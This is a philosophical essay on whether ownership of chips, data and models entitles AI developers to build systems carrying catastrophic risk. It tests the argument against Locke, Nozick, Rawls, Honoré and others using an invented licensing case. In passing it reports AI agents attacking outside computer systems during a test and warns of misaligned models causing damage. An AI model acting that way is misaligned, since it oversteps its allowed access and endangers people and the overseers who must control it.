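# Economic liberty and property rights as grounds for building risky AI systems

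## The argument that ownership permits risky AI development

Economic liberty is the freedom to work, trade, make contracts, own productive property and run a business. AI companies exercise all of these freedoms when they hire engineers, buy or rent compute (the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run AI systems), and sell access to their models. Some people conclude from this that whoever lawfully owns the chips, the data and the models, and the labour that goes into them, may build AI as they choose, and that a government needs a special justification to stop them.

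The idea that ownership permits risky uses of property has old roots in political philosophy. It has become more pressing because AI developers now warn that their own products carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm to very many people at once that is too large for whoever caused it to repair or pay for. Most of the people exposed to this risk never agreed to it, so the dispute is about whether owning something permits uses that endanger others without their consent.

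Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, makes a current version of the argument in *Locke, Meet Claude* (2026). He treats AI development as an extension of labour and therefore as a form of property, and concludes that "the burden falls on the government, not the citizen". Advocates of a "right to compute" have already won a similar statute in Montana, which the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises as a "default of freedom". Frazier argues for much less than an absolute right. He accepts that some regulation is legitimate and objects to rules made before there is evidence to support them. His examples, which include an emotional-resilience app and driverless cars, are mild.

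Stretched to cover a system that might kill people on a vast scale, the argument runs like this:

1. People own themselves and their labour.
2. Developers lawfully own or rent their compute, data and models.
3. An owner may use what they own in any way that violates no one's rights.
4. Building a system that only might cause a catastrophe violates no one's rights.
5. So the state may not forbid it.

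Frazier would probably not accept the fifth line as written, because he defends only a presumption against regulation. The absolute version is still worth testing, because that presumption rests on the first four lines and is only as strong as they are.

### Where the premises are open to dispute

The first premise is self-ownership, the thesis that each person has the same rights over their own body and labour that an owner has over a thing. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted private property and contract to replace the state, built his theory on it. An article from the libertarian Mises Institute describes his version as an "inalienable jurisdiction" over one's own body. Self-ownership alone does not make anyone the owner of external things such as computer chips, so defenders of the argument usually borrow from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke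 held that a person who mixes labour with something unowned makes it their own, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others.

Left-libertarians accept the first premise but dispute the second. They think everyone has some claim on the natural resources that end up in a data centre, so a developer never owns them as fully as it seems to. The second premise also faces a more ordinary doubt. Frazier notes that American courts have not yet settled whether copyright law lets developers train models on other people's works.

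The third premise is close to a truism. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of a minimal state, accepted something very like it. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets him as holding that people are morally free to do anything that does not violate someone else's rights. But ownership then adds very little, because someone who borrows a computer with permission is as free as its owner to use it in any way that wrongs nobody. What either of them may do depends on what rights other people have. Tony Honoré, a British jurist, would settle part of that question within the concept of ownership, because his list of what ownership includes contains a ban on harmful use.

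The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, and in particular on the words "only might". Nozick worried about how much risk one person may impose on another but never settled the question. Rothbard gives the premise its best support, since he wanted force used only against conduct that directly begins or immediately threatens an invasion of someone's person or property. Judges in cases about polluting factories and dangerous activities have often been willing to intervene earlier than Rothbard would allow.

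The fifth line does not follow from the other four without a further premise, that the state may forbid only what violates someone's rights. Nozick's version was that a state is legitimate only if it confines itself to protecting rights. American, German and European judges instead allow legislatures to restrict property and business for public safety, and they disagree about how good the reasons have to be. Even Nozick's premise may not be enough, because a state confined to protecting rights might still forbid an act that violates none in order to prevent a later violation, as a ban on drunk driving does when the road is empty.

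### Rights, liberties, risks and harms

The word "right" has at least two meanings that must be kept apart in this argument. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, distinguished them, and *Rights*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his definitions. A person has a claim-right that someone else do something (or refrain from it) if and only if that other person owes them a duty to do so. An employee has a claim-right to her wages because her employer owes them to her. A person has a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it. Anyone with a ticket has a liberty to sit in an empty, unreserved seat at the cinema, but a stranger who takes the seat first doesn't wrong them.

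A computer's owner has a claim-right that other people leave the machine alone, and a liberty to use it. The claim-right can be almost complete even though the liberty has many exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of these exceptions: an owner has no liberty to use the computer as a weapon, or to hack into somebody else's machine with it. Owning the laptop is no defence for a hacker, though it does mean that the police may not simply keep the laptop for their own use.

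If the third and fourth lines are true, the developer has a liberty to build, meaning it has no duty not to. The fifth line is about what other people may do to the developer, and a liberty alone does not settle that, just as the liberty to take the cinema seat does not oblige the stranger to leave it empty. Libertarians support the fifth line by adding a claim-right to the liberty. In Nozick's scheme, a person who may scratch her nose also has an enforceable claim that others not stop her.

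A lawyer would instead look for what Hohfeld called an immunity. A person has an immunity when somebody else cannot legally change that person's rights and duties. For example, the United States Congress cannot require Americans to kneel daily before a cross. To have a court strike down a licensing statute, a developer has to find an immunity that protects the training of AI models.

Moral rights rest on moral reasons, while legal rights come from the laws of a particular society. A landlord may have a legal right to evict a sick tenant in midwinter and still be morally wrong to do it. A slave had a moral right to leave that no court in a slave-holding state would enforce. A developer in a country with no AI statute is legally free to train whatever it likes, but this doesn't settle whether it is morally free to do so. Likewise, if a legislature passes a licensing law, the developer cannot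 answer it by claiming a moral right to build unless it also shows that the constitution recognises that right. Nozick's rights are moral rights, which he meant as a standard for judging laws. If they hold at all, they hold before any laws exist.

The last distinction is between risk and harm. A man who fires a rifle blindfolded across a public park and hits no one has imposed a risk but caused no injury. In *Property and Half-Torts*, the law professor Lee Anne Fennell (2007) argues that writers on property have blurred the two for decades by talking of a factory's "entitlement to pollute". She separates the factory's release of fumes from the harm that may follow, such as dirtying a neighbour's washing or damaging her lungs. When the law sides with the factory, the factory has only a liberty to carry on the activity that makes the fumes. It has no right that the washing get dirty, so it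 cannot complain if the wind changes or the neighbour takes the sheets in.

The split matters because a legislature can deal with either half alone. A court hearing a claim for damages normally waits for a harm and then traces it back to somebody's risky act, but a regulator can act on the risk before any harm occurs. Fennell also suggests that property boundaries let an owner take a gamble and keep the resulting gains or losses. A farmer who plants the wrong crop, for example, ruins his own field. When an activity is too big for the holding, some of the gains or losses fall on other people, so she describes property as a "leaky bucket of gambles". A risk of human extinction would be close to the most extreme case. The owner would keep the profits, while the loss would fall on everyone, including people who have never heard of the company and could do nothing useful to protect themselves.

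### The licence case

The following invented case makes it easier to compare different theories and laws by applying them to the same example. A company owns a data centre and wants to train a new model. It has bought the chips, acquired its data lawfully and paid its staff. Competent evaluators study the plan and estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will kill everyone. When a regulator refuses the company a licence, it replies that it owns the machines.

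With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.1% risk of death for each person gives an expected toll of about 8.2 million deaths. A utilitarian or a cost-benefit analyst would add up losses across people in this way. Nozick rejected that kind of sum because he thought there was no social entity that suffers the total, "only individual people". Under a theory like his, the question is whether imposing a 0.1% chance of death on one person without her agreement wrongs her.

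The expected toll of 8.2 million deaths can also mislead, because in the licence case the model kills either nobody or everybody. Suppose instead that a pollutant gave each person on Earth an independent 0.1% chance of dying. The expected toll and the individual risk would be the same, but the number of deaths would almost certainly be within a few thousand of 8.2 million, and billions of survivors could sue, punish and tighten the rules. If the model killed everybody, no one would be left to do this, which is a problem for any theory that lets owners take risks so long as they pay compensation afterwards.

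In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the AI developer Dario Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. He is right, but the case doesn't depend on the risk being fixed. The 1 in 1,000 is the chance for this model, with the safeguards the company proposes, on the day the regulator decides. If better safeguards would lower it, the regulator has a reason to say "not yet" instead of "never". The objection also doesn't help the company, because a builder is answerable for a risk that depends on its own choices. The case is more artificial in supposing that anyone could supply so exact a number. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI admits how hard it is to make safety arguments for AI models as rigorous as those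 for aviation or nuclear power.

Leaders of AI companies, and the companies themselves, have warned of the danger. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that autonomous misbehaviour by AI could in extreme cases threaten humanity, and that serious risks to public safety "are clearly here". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's Astra model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and warns that a misaligned model with such skills could do damage during internal development as well as after release. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during a test, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused catastrophic damage.

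Current proposals come close to the refused licence as well. Amodei's earlier plan would have let government block the deployment of a dangerous model. His later plan would also let regulators block training when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI altogether, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

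### Free expression and the benefits of AI

Developers and their allies also make two other arguments that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is free expression. When the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Judge Rita Lin put the label on hold, partly because the evidence indicated that officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public. That complaint doesn't depend on ownership, since a company that rented all its chips could make it too. It does depend on why the government acted, and the regulator in the licence case acts because of what the model might do, whatever the company has said. Frazier reports that Lin also recognised a constitutional liberty to follow a chosen profession without unreasonable government interference. That part of the ruling concerns economic liberty and belongs with the ownership argument.

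The second argument is that AI will do enormous good. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter systems. This may be the better of the two arguments for building AI, but it is a different kind of argument from the one about ownership. An owner who relies on a right does not have to show that the model is useful, while someone who relies on benefits has to weigh them against the dangers and concede if the dangers are greater. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept this. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and OpenAI's leaders, in a passage quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human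 control over the future.

The two arguments do not combine well either. A developer who agrees with Nozick that nobody may sacrifice one person for the good of others cannot tell a woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death that the cures will be worth it to everybody else. The developer has to show instead that exposing her to that chance does not wrong her.

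## Self-ownership and the case for free enterprise

The company in the licence case says it owns its machines. Defences of that claim usually go back to Locke's idea that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them. Locke argued that a man owns his labour, so a stranger who takes apples the man has picked from a wild tree also takes his labour. He thought that picking the apples wrongs nobody while plenty remain, just as a man who drinks from a river wrongs nobody when he leaves a whole river for the next person.

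Nozick found Locke's conclusion more convincing than the argument for it. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or only waste the juice. He kept a weaker form of Locke's condition, under which a person may take unowned things if nobody else ends up worse off. *Self-Ownership, Property Right and Freedom*, a University of Georgia thesis, points out that the person doesn't need other people's consent first.

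Nozick held that what people own depends on history. In his view, they are entitled to whatever they justly took from the unowned world or received in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, and past injustices call for repair. In his most famous example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick thought nobody could complain, because the money belonged to the fans and they chose to spend it that way.

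The Chamberlain argument extends easily to an AI company. Investors put in their own money, a chip maker sells processors, engineers accept salaries, and customers pay for access to the model. If all of them were entitled to what they gave up and agreed to the exchange, the company is as entitled to its data centre as Chamberlain is to his money. On this view, people have a right to run a business because they may use what they own, hire anyone who wants the job and sell to anyone who wants the product, so the right does not depend on the state granting it.

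Nozick also considered interference serious because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seizing what somebody's work has produced takes the hours she spent on it without her consent. He placed the right "to determine what shall be done with" a thing at the centre of ownership. A regulator who refuses the licence leaves the machines where they are but takes over part of that decision, so the company has some grounds for complaint. But the argument applies to the company only through the people who invest and work in it, since a company has no body or labour of its own.

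### Are economic liberties basic?

Some people, including the political philosopher John Tomasi, find self-ownership implausible but still think that running a business deserves strong protection. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), Tomasi starts from the theory of John Rawls, the leading egalitarian liberal of the twentieth century, and tries to derive a much more capitalist conclusion from it.

Rawls gave priority to certain "basic liberties", such as freedom of conscience, speech and association, equal political rights, and the freedom and integrity of the person. Under his theory, a government may limit a basic liberty only to protect basic liberties, never just to make people richer or the economy more efficient. A liberty is basic only if all citizens need it to develop two capacities, which Tomasi describes as shaping a life of one's own and respecting other people's right to do the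 same. The only economic liberties Rawls considered basic were owning personal property and choosing an occupation. He didn't include owning factories and other productive property.

Tomasi would count owning a business as a basic liberty, along with deciding many of the terms on which one works. He invents a woman called Amy whose life plan is to run a dog-washing business, Pup-in-the-Tub. Most people don't share Amy's ambition, but most people don't want to campaign for a presidential candidate either, and Rawls still made political liberty basic for everyone. In *Reply to Samuel Freeman*, Tomasi argues that religious freedom would be poor if it let people choose their faith but not how many days a week they went to services. He thinks Rawls treats work in much the same way.

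The reply is to Samuel Freeman, a philosopher who defends Rawls and had criticised the book in *Can Economic Liberties Be Basic Liberties?*, an essay for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Freeman observes that most people run their lives well without owning any capital. If a liberty were basic whenever it mattered to some people's plans, workers in Northern Europe could claim a basic right to strike or to unemployment benefits, because their plans depend on those. He also thinks Tomasi's proposal would restrict government far too much, because a government that could limit economic liberty only to protect other basic liberties could not tax people to pay for schools, forbid price-fixing or force the sale of land for a railway.

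Tomasi answers that his economic liberties are strong but narrow. They don't include a right to keep all of one's pre-tax income, and he concedes that they give nobody a right to "completely unregulated activity across all economic domains". *Are The Economic Liberties Basic?* (2014) argues that this leaves Tomasi with a dilemma, because his claim is either one that an ordinary follower of Rawls could accept or one that rules out even minimal taxation, depending on how he states it. Pierson (2015), in *Dream Capitalism*, also sides with Rawls. Freeman seems to have the stronger argument, since each concession Tomasi makes brings him closer to the view he set out to replace.

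But even if Tomasi were right, and building AI were as basic a liberty as worship, the company would gain little. Freedom of conscience did not entitle the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo to make nerve gas. Rawls allows a government to limit one person's basic liberty to protect another's, and he counts the integrity of the person among the basic liberties. A regulator who refuses a licence because the model might kill everybody is therefore giving a reason that counts even against a basic liberty. Tomasi's ranking would be far more useful to a company whose regulator wanted to protect jobs or redistribute profits.

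### The presumption of liberty

Even without appealing to basic liberties, one can hold that people may do as they like until someone gives a good enough reason to stop them. This is the presumption of liberty, which Frazier relies on when he puts the burden of justification on the government. One reason for it is that a ban is backed by force, and whoever uses force should have to justify it. Another is that someone who wants to open a bakery can't prove it will never cause any harm, because the list of possible harms is endless, while an objector has to establish only one. A third is that it is hard to tell in advance which experiments will turn out well, so requiring everyone to demonstrate the benefits first would prevent many good ones.

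In technology policy, the same idea is called "permissionless innovation". Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In the institute's *Weekend Interview* from March 2025, he says it "is just about freedom" and mocks the precautionary alternative as "mother, may I". He has since applied it mostly to the question of who should regulate AI. He told one House subcommittee that American developers risk being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local ones. Thierer (2025) also testified in September at a hearing on whether the United States should have a single national strategy for AI.

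As the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. American drug regulation takes the opposite approach, requiring a drug maker to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Some officials in the Trump administration have wanted to treat AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), an opinion piece that disapproves of the idea.

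In the licence case, the regulator can meet the burden of producing evidence even under Thierer's rule, because it has an estimate from competent evaluators about this particular model, not just a general unease about technology. Thierer might reply that a 1 in 1,000 chance is too speculative to count as concrete, but it is hard to think of better evidence that a regulator could have before a disaster that would kill everyone. His fallback of targeted laws also depends on learning from mistakes, which nobody could do if the first mistake killed everyone.

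The presumption determines who has to give a reason and who wins if nobody gives one. How strong the reason must be is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the claims of the people in danger.

### The people in danger own themselves too

The woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death is as much a self-owner as anyone at the company. If the boundary around a person is too strong for the state to cross, it is also too strong for the developer to cross. If the developer replies that the boundary is weaker, it loses its own protection against the state. Her claim is arguably stronger than the developer's, because she owns her body directly, while the developer's right to its chips derives from other people's labour through a long series of exchanges.

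In *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, the commentator Jeffrey Wernick argues that people debate who should hold the power of AI when they should first ask what rights everybody else has against whoever holds it. He would give people property in their personal data and let courts make AI companies pay for the damage they do, without a licensing agency. This is a reasonable remedy when a company misuses someone's data, but it does little for a person who objects that AI might kill her along with everyone else, since no court would be left to award damages.

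Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, shows that minor pollution poses an awkward problem for libertarians. He imagines a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toasters whose only effect is to make people a little itchy once a year. If it lands on someone's skin without her permission, it infringes her self-ownership. Defenders of self-ownership have traditionally refused to consider how much an infringement hurts, with good reason, because doing so would let the state take a little of a rich man's money on the ground that he will hardly miss it. But if the size of the harm is irrelevant, it takes as much social good to justify the itch as to justify removing somebody's kidney. Most industry and transport would then have to stop, and perhaps most uses of fire.

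Small risks cause the same trouble, since every aeroplane puts the people beneath it in slight danger. *Libertarianism and Pollution* repeats the economist David Friedman's example of an even smaller intrusion. Pointing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house plainly violates his rights, and if his control over his land is absolute, so does pointing a flashlight at it.

Sobel finds that the most careful attempt to define self-ownership makes the problem worse. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, three left-libertarians, define full self-ownership as roughly the strongest set of rights over oneself that everybody can have at once. When one person's freedom to use what he owns conflicts with another's right against intrusion, they give priority to the right against intrusion. They admit that somebody putting out a dangerous fire would therefore violate a stranger's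 rights if he accidentally sent a chip of stone flying a hundred yards and it flicked the stranger's hand. Hardly anyone could follow such a rule, and an AI company would find it harder than most. If a flick of the hand is a violation, imposing a 1 in 1,000 chance of death surely looks like one too, unless risk by itself doesn't count as crossing a boundary.

### Weaker rights and elbow room

Most libertarians respond by allowing exceptions. Nozick would let people cross some boundaries if they pay compensation. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka suggest that a defender of self-ownership could make exceptions where the chance of an intrusion is very small, the harm trivial, the intrusion impossible to foresee, or the benefit to others enormous. In the licence case, the harm is death and the evaluators have foreseen it, so the company would have to argue that the chance is very small or the benefit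 enormous.

Sobel has several objections to an exception for small risks. It would permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger if the gun had enough chambers, and a state lottery that picked a few citizens at random and took their organs. It also treats a tiny risk to one person the same as an equal risk to a billion people. Small risks also add up. If a hundred companies each trained a model with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one of them did so, even though no company had exceeded the limit.

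Otsuka's version of self-ownership would suit the company much better. It forbids intentionally using people as a means, but not every unintended harm. An AI developer who exposes the woman to a side effect does not use her as a means, so on this version her self-ownership gives her no complaint. But Sobel points out that it also gives her no complaint against a neighbour who blows up his own house to build a new one, foreseeing that the blast will destroy part of her body. Self-ownership loses most of its point if it does not protect her in such a case.

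Sobel thinks that a defender of self-ownership should let the strength of its protection depend on how serious the harm is, a view he develops in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. One may then borrow a tennis racket without asking in order to save a life, but may not take a kidney. He suggests, purely as an illustration, that an act might have to do twenty times as much good as the harm it inflicts. At that ratio, the 8.2 million expected deaths in the licence case would require benefits worth 164 million lives. The company might claim that much for a model that cured most diseases, but it would then be relying on the benefits of AI rather than on ownership. A column from the libertarian Mises Institute discusses the philosopher Nicola Mulkeen's worry that weighing of this kind makes rights less important than adding to social utility.

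Eric Mack of Tulane University denies that libertarians need to weaken rights. In "Elbow Room for Rights" (2015), he argues that any sensible account of people's rights must leave them room to exercise those rights. If starting a car or lighting a barbecue violated the neighbours' rights, hardly anyone could do anything with what they owned. He concludes that these minor intrusions are not boundary crossings. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) makes a similar case against Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, arguing that if every stray chip of stone counts as a violation, either everyone's rights are violated all the time or nobody can use their liberties.

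Mack's appeal to elbow room is the most promising of the replies, because it explains why there should be exceptions instead of just listing them. Neighbours put up with each other's smoke and exhaust, and each gets the same freedom in return. Sobel remarks that everything then depends on what counts as paralysing people. The company has a weak case on that question, because if the regulator refuses the licence, it can still rent out its chips or train a safer model. Very few people could ever use a permission to risk everyone's life, so most would bear the danger without gaining a matching freedom. But driving kills people too, and Mack's argument gives no threshold for how likely a death must be before an ordinary risk becomes a wrong.

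The company therefore has a presumption in its favour. A regulator would wrong it by refusing the licence out of dislike or without evidence of danger. This regulator, however, has evidence of danger to other people. The company can still reply that none of them has been harmed yet, and self-ownership does not settle whether the risk of harm alone wrongs them.

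## What ownership includes: Honoré and the ban on harmful use

When the company in the licence case says that it owns its machines, it is claiming several rights at once. The best-known list of these rights comes from Honoré's essay "Ownership", first published in *Oxford Essays in Jurisprudence* in 1961. Honoré held Oxford's chair of civil law and also worked on Roman law and legal causation (Hodgson, 2012, *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). He wanted to describe ownership as lawyers already understood it, and he thought that owning an umbrella meant much the same thing in England, France, Russia and China.

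Honoré divided full ownership into eleven incidents, which are the separate rights, duties and liabilities that make up ownership.

| Incident | What it means for a cluster of AI chips |
|---|---|
| Right to possess | The company may keep the chips in its own building and lock everyone else out. |
| Right to use | It may run its own work on them. |
| Right to manage | It decides who else may use them, and on what terms. |
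| Right to the income | It keeps the fees that customers pay for processing time. |
| Right to the capital | It may sell the chips, give them away, wear them out or scrap them. |
| Right to security | Nobody may simply take the chips from it, as long as it stays solvent. |
| Transmissibility | If another firm absorbs the company, the chips pass to that firm. |
| Absence of term | Its rights have no expiry date, unlike a three-year lease. |
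| Prohibition of harmful use | It may not use the chips in ways that harm other people. |
| Liability to execution | A court may seize the chips to pay its debts. |
| Residuarity | When a customer's rental ends, full control returns to the company. |

An owner doesn't need all eleven. *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship or, Ownership, duty free*, an academic talk about the duties of owners, points out that Honoré considered none of them essential, so anyone who holds enough of them counts as an owner. For example, a company that may not resell its chips abroad still owns them.

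### The ban and Waldron's knife

Honoré illustrated the ban on harmful use with examples. A man may drive his car where he likes but not run his neighbour down with it, and he may let off fireworks on Guy Fawkes night but not set fire to the house next door. Honoré remarked that such limits are so familiar that people seldom think of them as part of ownership, but he thought ownership would be destructive without them.

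Honoré's list describes the fullest ownership that a developed legal system recognises, and it includes the ban on harmful use. On his account, an owner never had the freedom to use a thing harmfully, so a state that stops a man from burning down his neighbour's house does not take away anything he owned. If full ownership instead meant the freedom to do anything at all with a thing, each limit the law set for the public good would look like a loss that the state had to justify.

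Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks the ban does not belong on the list. As the talk retells his objection, nobody may stab another person, whether they own the knife, borrowed it or stole it. Waldron calls the ban a "general background constraint", which applies to everybody and has nothing to do with property.

Waldron's own account of ownership is much thinner than Honoré's. An owner is the person whose decision society upholds as final when people disagree about what to do with a thing. The disagreements Waldron has in mind are rival claims to direct the thing, as when one person wants to use a data centre to train models and another wants to use it to render films. Someone who objects to being stabbed is not claiming the right to direct the knife, and a woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death is not claiming the right to direct the company's chips. The company's final say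 over how its machines are used therefore doesn't settle her objection.

Waldron seems to be right about where the duty comes from. Honoré could still answer that a description of ownership that left the duty out would mislead, because a person who could drive a car with no duty to avoid pedestrians would have more freedom than any car owner has ever had. The company's argument that it may use its property this way because it owns it fails whichever of them is right. If the ban is part of ownership, the company has to show that its use is not harmful before it can claim ownership as a reason to go ahead. If the ban comes from outside, ownership only settles who chooses among the permissible uses, and the company needs another reason to think this use is permissible.

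Libertarians would agree. Nozick joked that his property rights in his knife let him leave it wherever he wanted, except in somebody's chest.

Some philosophers have doubted that ownership is compatible with special duties at all. Locke thought that people own themselves even though they may not kill themselves or sell themselves into slavery. Kant accepted the same duties and concluded that a person can be his own master but not his own owner, because an owner may dispose of a thing as he pleases. If Kant was right, the first premise of the argument for risky AI is false. *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship* agrees with Kant and suggests other words for authority that carries duties of its own. A parent is a child's guardian, and someone who has the original United States Constitution is its steward, who would wrong other people by using it as a dartboard.

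The word "steward" doesn't quite describe what the developer of a powerful model should be. A steward in this sense has to preserve something for other people's benefit, but the people who fear a dangerous model would mostly be glad if the developer deleted it.

### Duties that come with owning a dangerous thing

Even if Waldron is right, owning something can change what a person has to do. In an example from the same talk, Patricia walks along a canyon road and sees two boulders teetering above a man who hasn't noticed them. One boulder is on her land and the other is on public land. Many people would say she had a stronger reason to check her own boulder the day before than the other one, which suggests that owners have duties that other people lack.

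The speaker accepts that Patricia has such a duty but traces it to risk:

1. Anyone whose permissible activity puts other people at risk has to keep the risk low, and may have to pay for the damage.
2. Owning things is a permissible activity.
3. Owning things puts other people at risk, because it keeps them away. A stranger can't walk into a house to make sure that the water heater won't explode.
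4. So owners have to inspect their property and make it safe, and may have to pay if it hurts someone.

The third step is the doubtful one. The speaker concedes that, strictly speaking, ownership makes outsiders less certain about a danger, and that theories of risk differ on whether that uncertainty increases the danger.

An AI developer fits the argument better than most owners do. It uses its right to exclude outsiders from its data centre, model and test results, so they can't check the danger for themselves. The company therefore has a stronger duty than anyone else to find out what the model might do, and weak grounds for complaint when a regulator asks to see the evidence. The argument doesn't show that the company has to stop, though, because it assumes the activity is permissible and concerns only how carefully the owner must carry it out.

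Edward Ti, a property lawyer, asks more of owners. During the pandemic, section 82 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020) temporarily barred landlords in England and Wales from evicting business tenants over unpaid rent. Landlords kept the right to evict but had to wait to use it, and only an express written waiver counted as giving it up. Such a law is usually defended as useful in an emergency. *Of landlords and tenants* (Ti, 2022) adds a defence based on property itself, arguing that Honoré's ban on harmful use already covered the landlords. Many people would have suffered if every landlord had enforced the rent at the same time, so on Ti's account holding back was part of what landlords owed as owners.

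This stretches Honoré's ban on harmful use a long way. A landlord who evicts one shop for unpaid rent isn't doing anything much like driving a car at his neighbour. Most of the harm came from the pandemic, and the rest from what thousands of landlords might have done together. If "harmful use" covers that, a government could defend nearly any rule by saying that the owner never had the freedom, and ownership would protect very little. Libertarians have good reason to worry about this argument. The licence case stretches the ban much less, because the deaths would follow from the company's use of its own machines.

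### Harm that may never happen

The company can point out that, by the evaluators' estimate, its chips will hurt nobody in 999 cases out of 1,000. It is then unclear whether training the model is a harmful use. Honoré accepted that people would disagree about what counts as harmful and how much inconvenience neighbours should tolerate, but he offered no test for a use that risks harm without being certain to cause it.

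Applying Honoré's ban on harmful use requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and that judgement has to come from outside the ban. If a use is harmful only when it ends in harm, a man who sets off rockets beside a thatched roof does nothing wrong on the nights when the thatch doesn't catch fire. He can't know whether he is obeying the rule until afterwards, so it can't help him decide whether to light the fuse. But if every use that might harm somebody is harmful, the ban forbids even driving a car.

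Fennell's distinction between a risky activity and the harm that may follow makes the choice clearer. When a factory's fumes bother a neighbour, she says, the law has to decide whether the factory may emit them, and then who bears the cost of that decision. This produces four possible rules:

- The factory may emit fumes but pays for the damage.
- It may emit them and pays nothing.
- It has to stop at its own expense.
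- It has to stop, and the neighbour pays what stopping costs.

An Arizona court applied something close to the last rule in 1972, when it shut down a cattle feedlot on public health grounds and made the housing developer who had complained pay for the move.

In the licence case, the two rules that let the company go ahead have the same effect, since nobody would be left to collect the damages. So the regulator can either let the company take the risk without paying damages or stop it, and if it stops the company, somebody has to bear the cost of the idle chips. Ownership might matter here, because a company that bought its chips in good faith could ask for compensation even if it has no claim to the licence. But the company shouldn't be too hopeful, since Fennell notes that courts very rarely make anyone else bear the cost of stopping.

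Fennell also gives the company a better reply than any it has made so far. A ban is in one respect more coercive than a permission, because the company is certain to lose something and the state will use force to enforce the ban. A permission only makes harm to the neighbour possible, since the wind may change or she may take her washing in.

That is a fair point about washing, but nobody can take precautions against a model that kills everyone, and the evaluators have already counted the luck in their estimate.

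In another of Fennell's examples, Andrew sprays weedkiller in a community garden and puts Betty's vegetables at risk. She may cover them with a tarpaulin but may not puncture his chemical tank, because he owns it. Owning the tank gives him no right to spray, but others can't easily stop him lawfully, which may be why owning equipment feels so much like having permission to use it. Protesters may not smash the company's chips either, but a regulator can refuse the licence without touching the chips.

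The refusal can also be narrow. Fennell suggests treating a factory that filters its fumes as carrying on a different activity from one that doesn't. Similarly, the regulator can forbid only the training of this model with these safeguards, and the company would still have all eleven of Honoré's incidents.

So Honoré's account lets the regulator refuse the licence without making the company any less of an owner, provided that a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone counts as a harmful use. It would be odd to forbid setting fire to one house but not object to taking that risk. But the objection would come from the size of the danger and what the company owes to other people, which are not on Honoré's list.

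### Owning, renting, holding and releasing

Developers often own less than the argument assumes. Suppose the company in the licence case sells its data centre to a cloud provider and rents back the same chips for the same training run. It now has a right to use them for a fixed term and very little else on Honoré's list. The provider has the right to manage the chips, collects the income and regains full control when the term ends. The company no longer owns the machines, but the danger is the same. If owning the chips made the training permissible, selling them should have made it impermissible, which hardly anyone would accept.

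Renting also makes Waldron's view look more attractive than Honoré's. Honoré's list puts the duty on the owner, which is now the provider, and the provider may not know what its customer is training. Waldron's background duty applies to the customer directly. The provider still has some responsibility, because its position is rather like Patricia's. It controls the building, can ask what an unusually large order is for, and can cut the customer off.

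Once training is over, the company has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Honoré's incidents fit a file of numbers less well than they fit a rack of chips. If a thief copies the weights, the company still has them, so its possession consists mostly of keeping other people from getting a copy. Storing the file is hardly a use, so the ban on harmful use barely applies to it. Patricia wasn't using her boulder either, and her duty to inspect it and make it safe suits this case better. For a developer, that duty would mean guarding the weights against theft and finding out what they can do before running them widely.

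Finally, the company might publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Honoré would include giving a thing away in the owner's right to the capital. But if a stranger then removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital, the harmful use is the stranger's. The company could cite its ownership to justify the release, then deny responsibility for the attack on the grounds that it no longer owns the model.

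This argument fails under Fennell's distinction because publishing the weights is itself the risky activity, and the company published them while it still had complete control. The company may be less to blame because a stranger's decision came between the release and the harm, especially if nobody could have foreseen the attack. But giving up control afterwards doesn't reduce its blame, just as Patricia would be no less to blame for pushing her boulder off the ledge if she gave it away as it fell. The company also can't recall the copies, so a regulator who wants to prevent a dangerous release has to act before the company publishes the weights.

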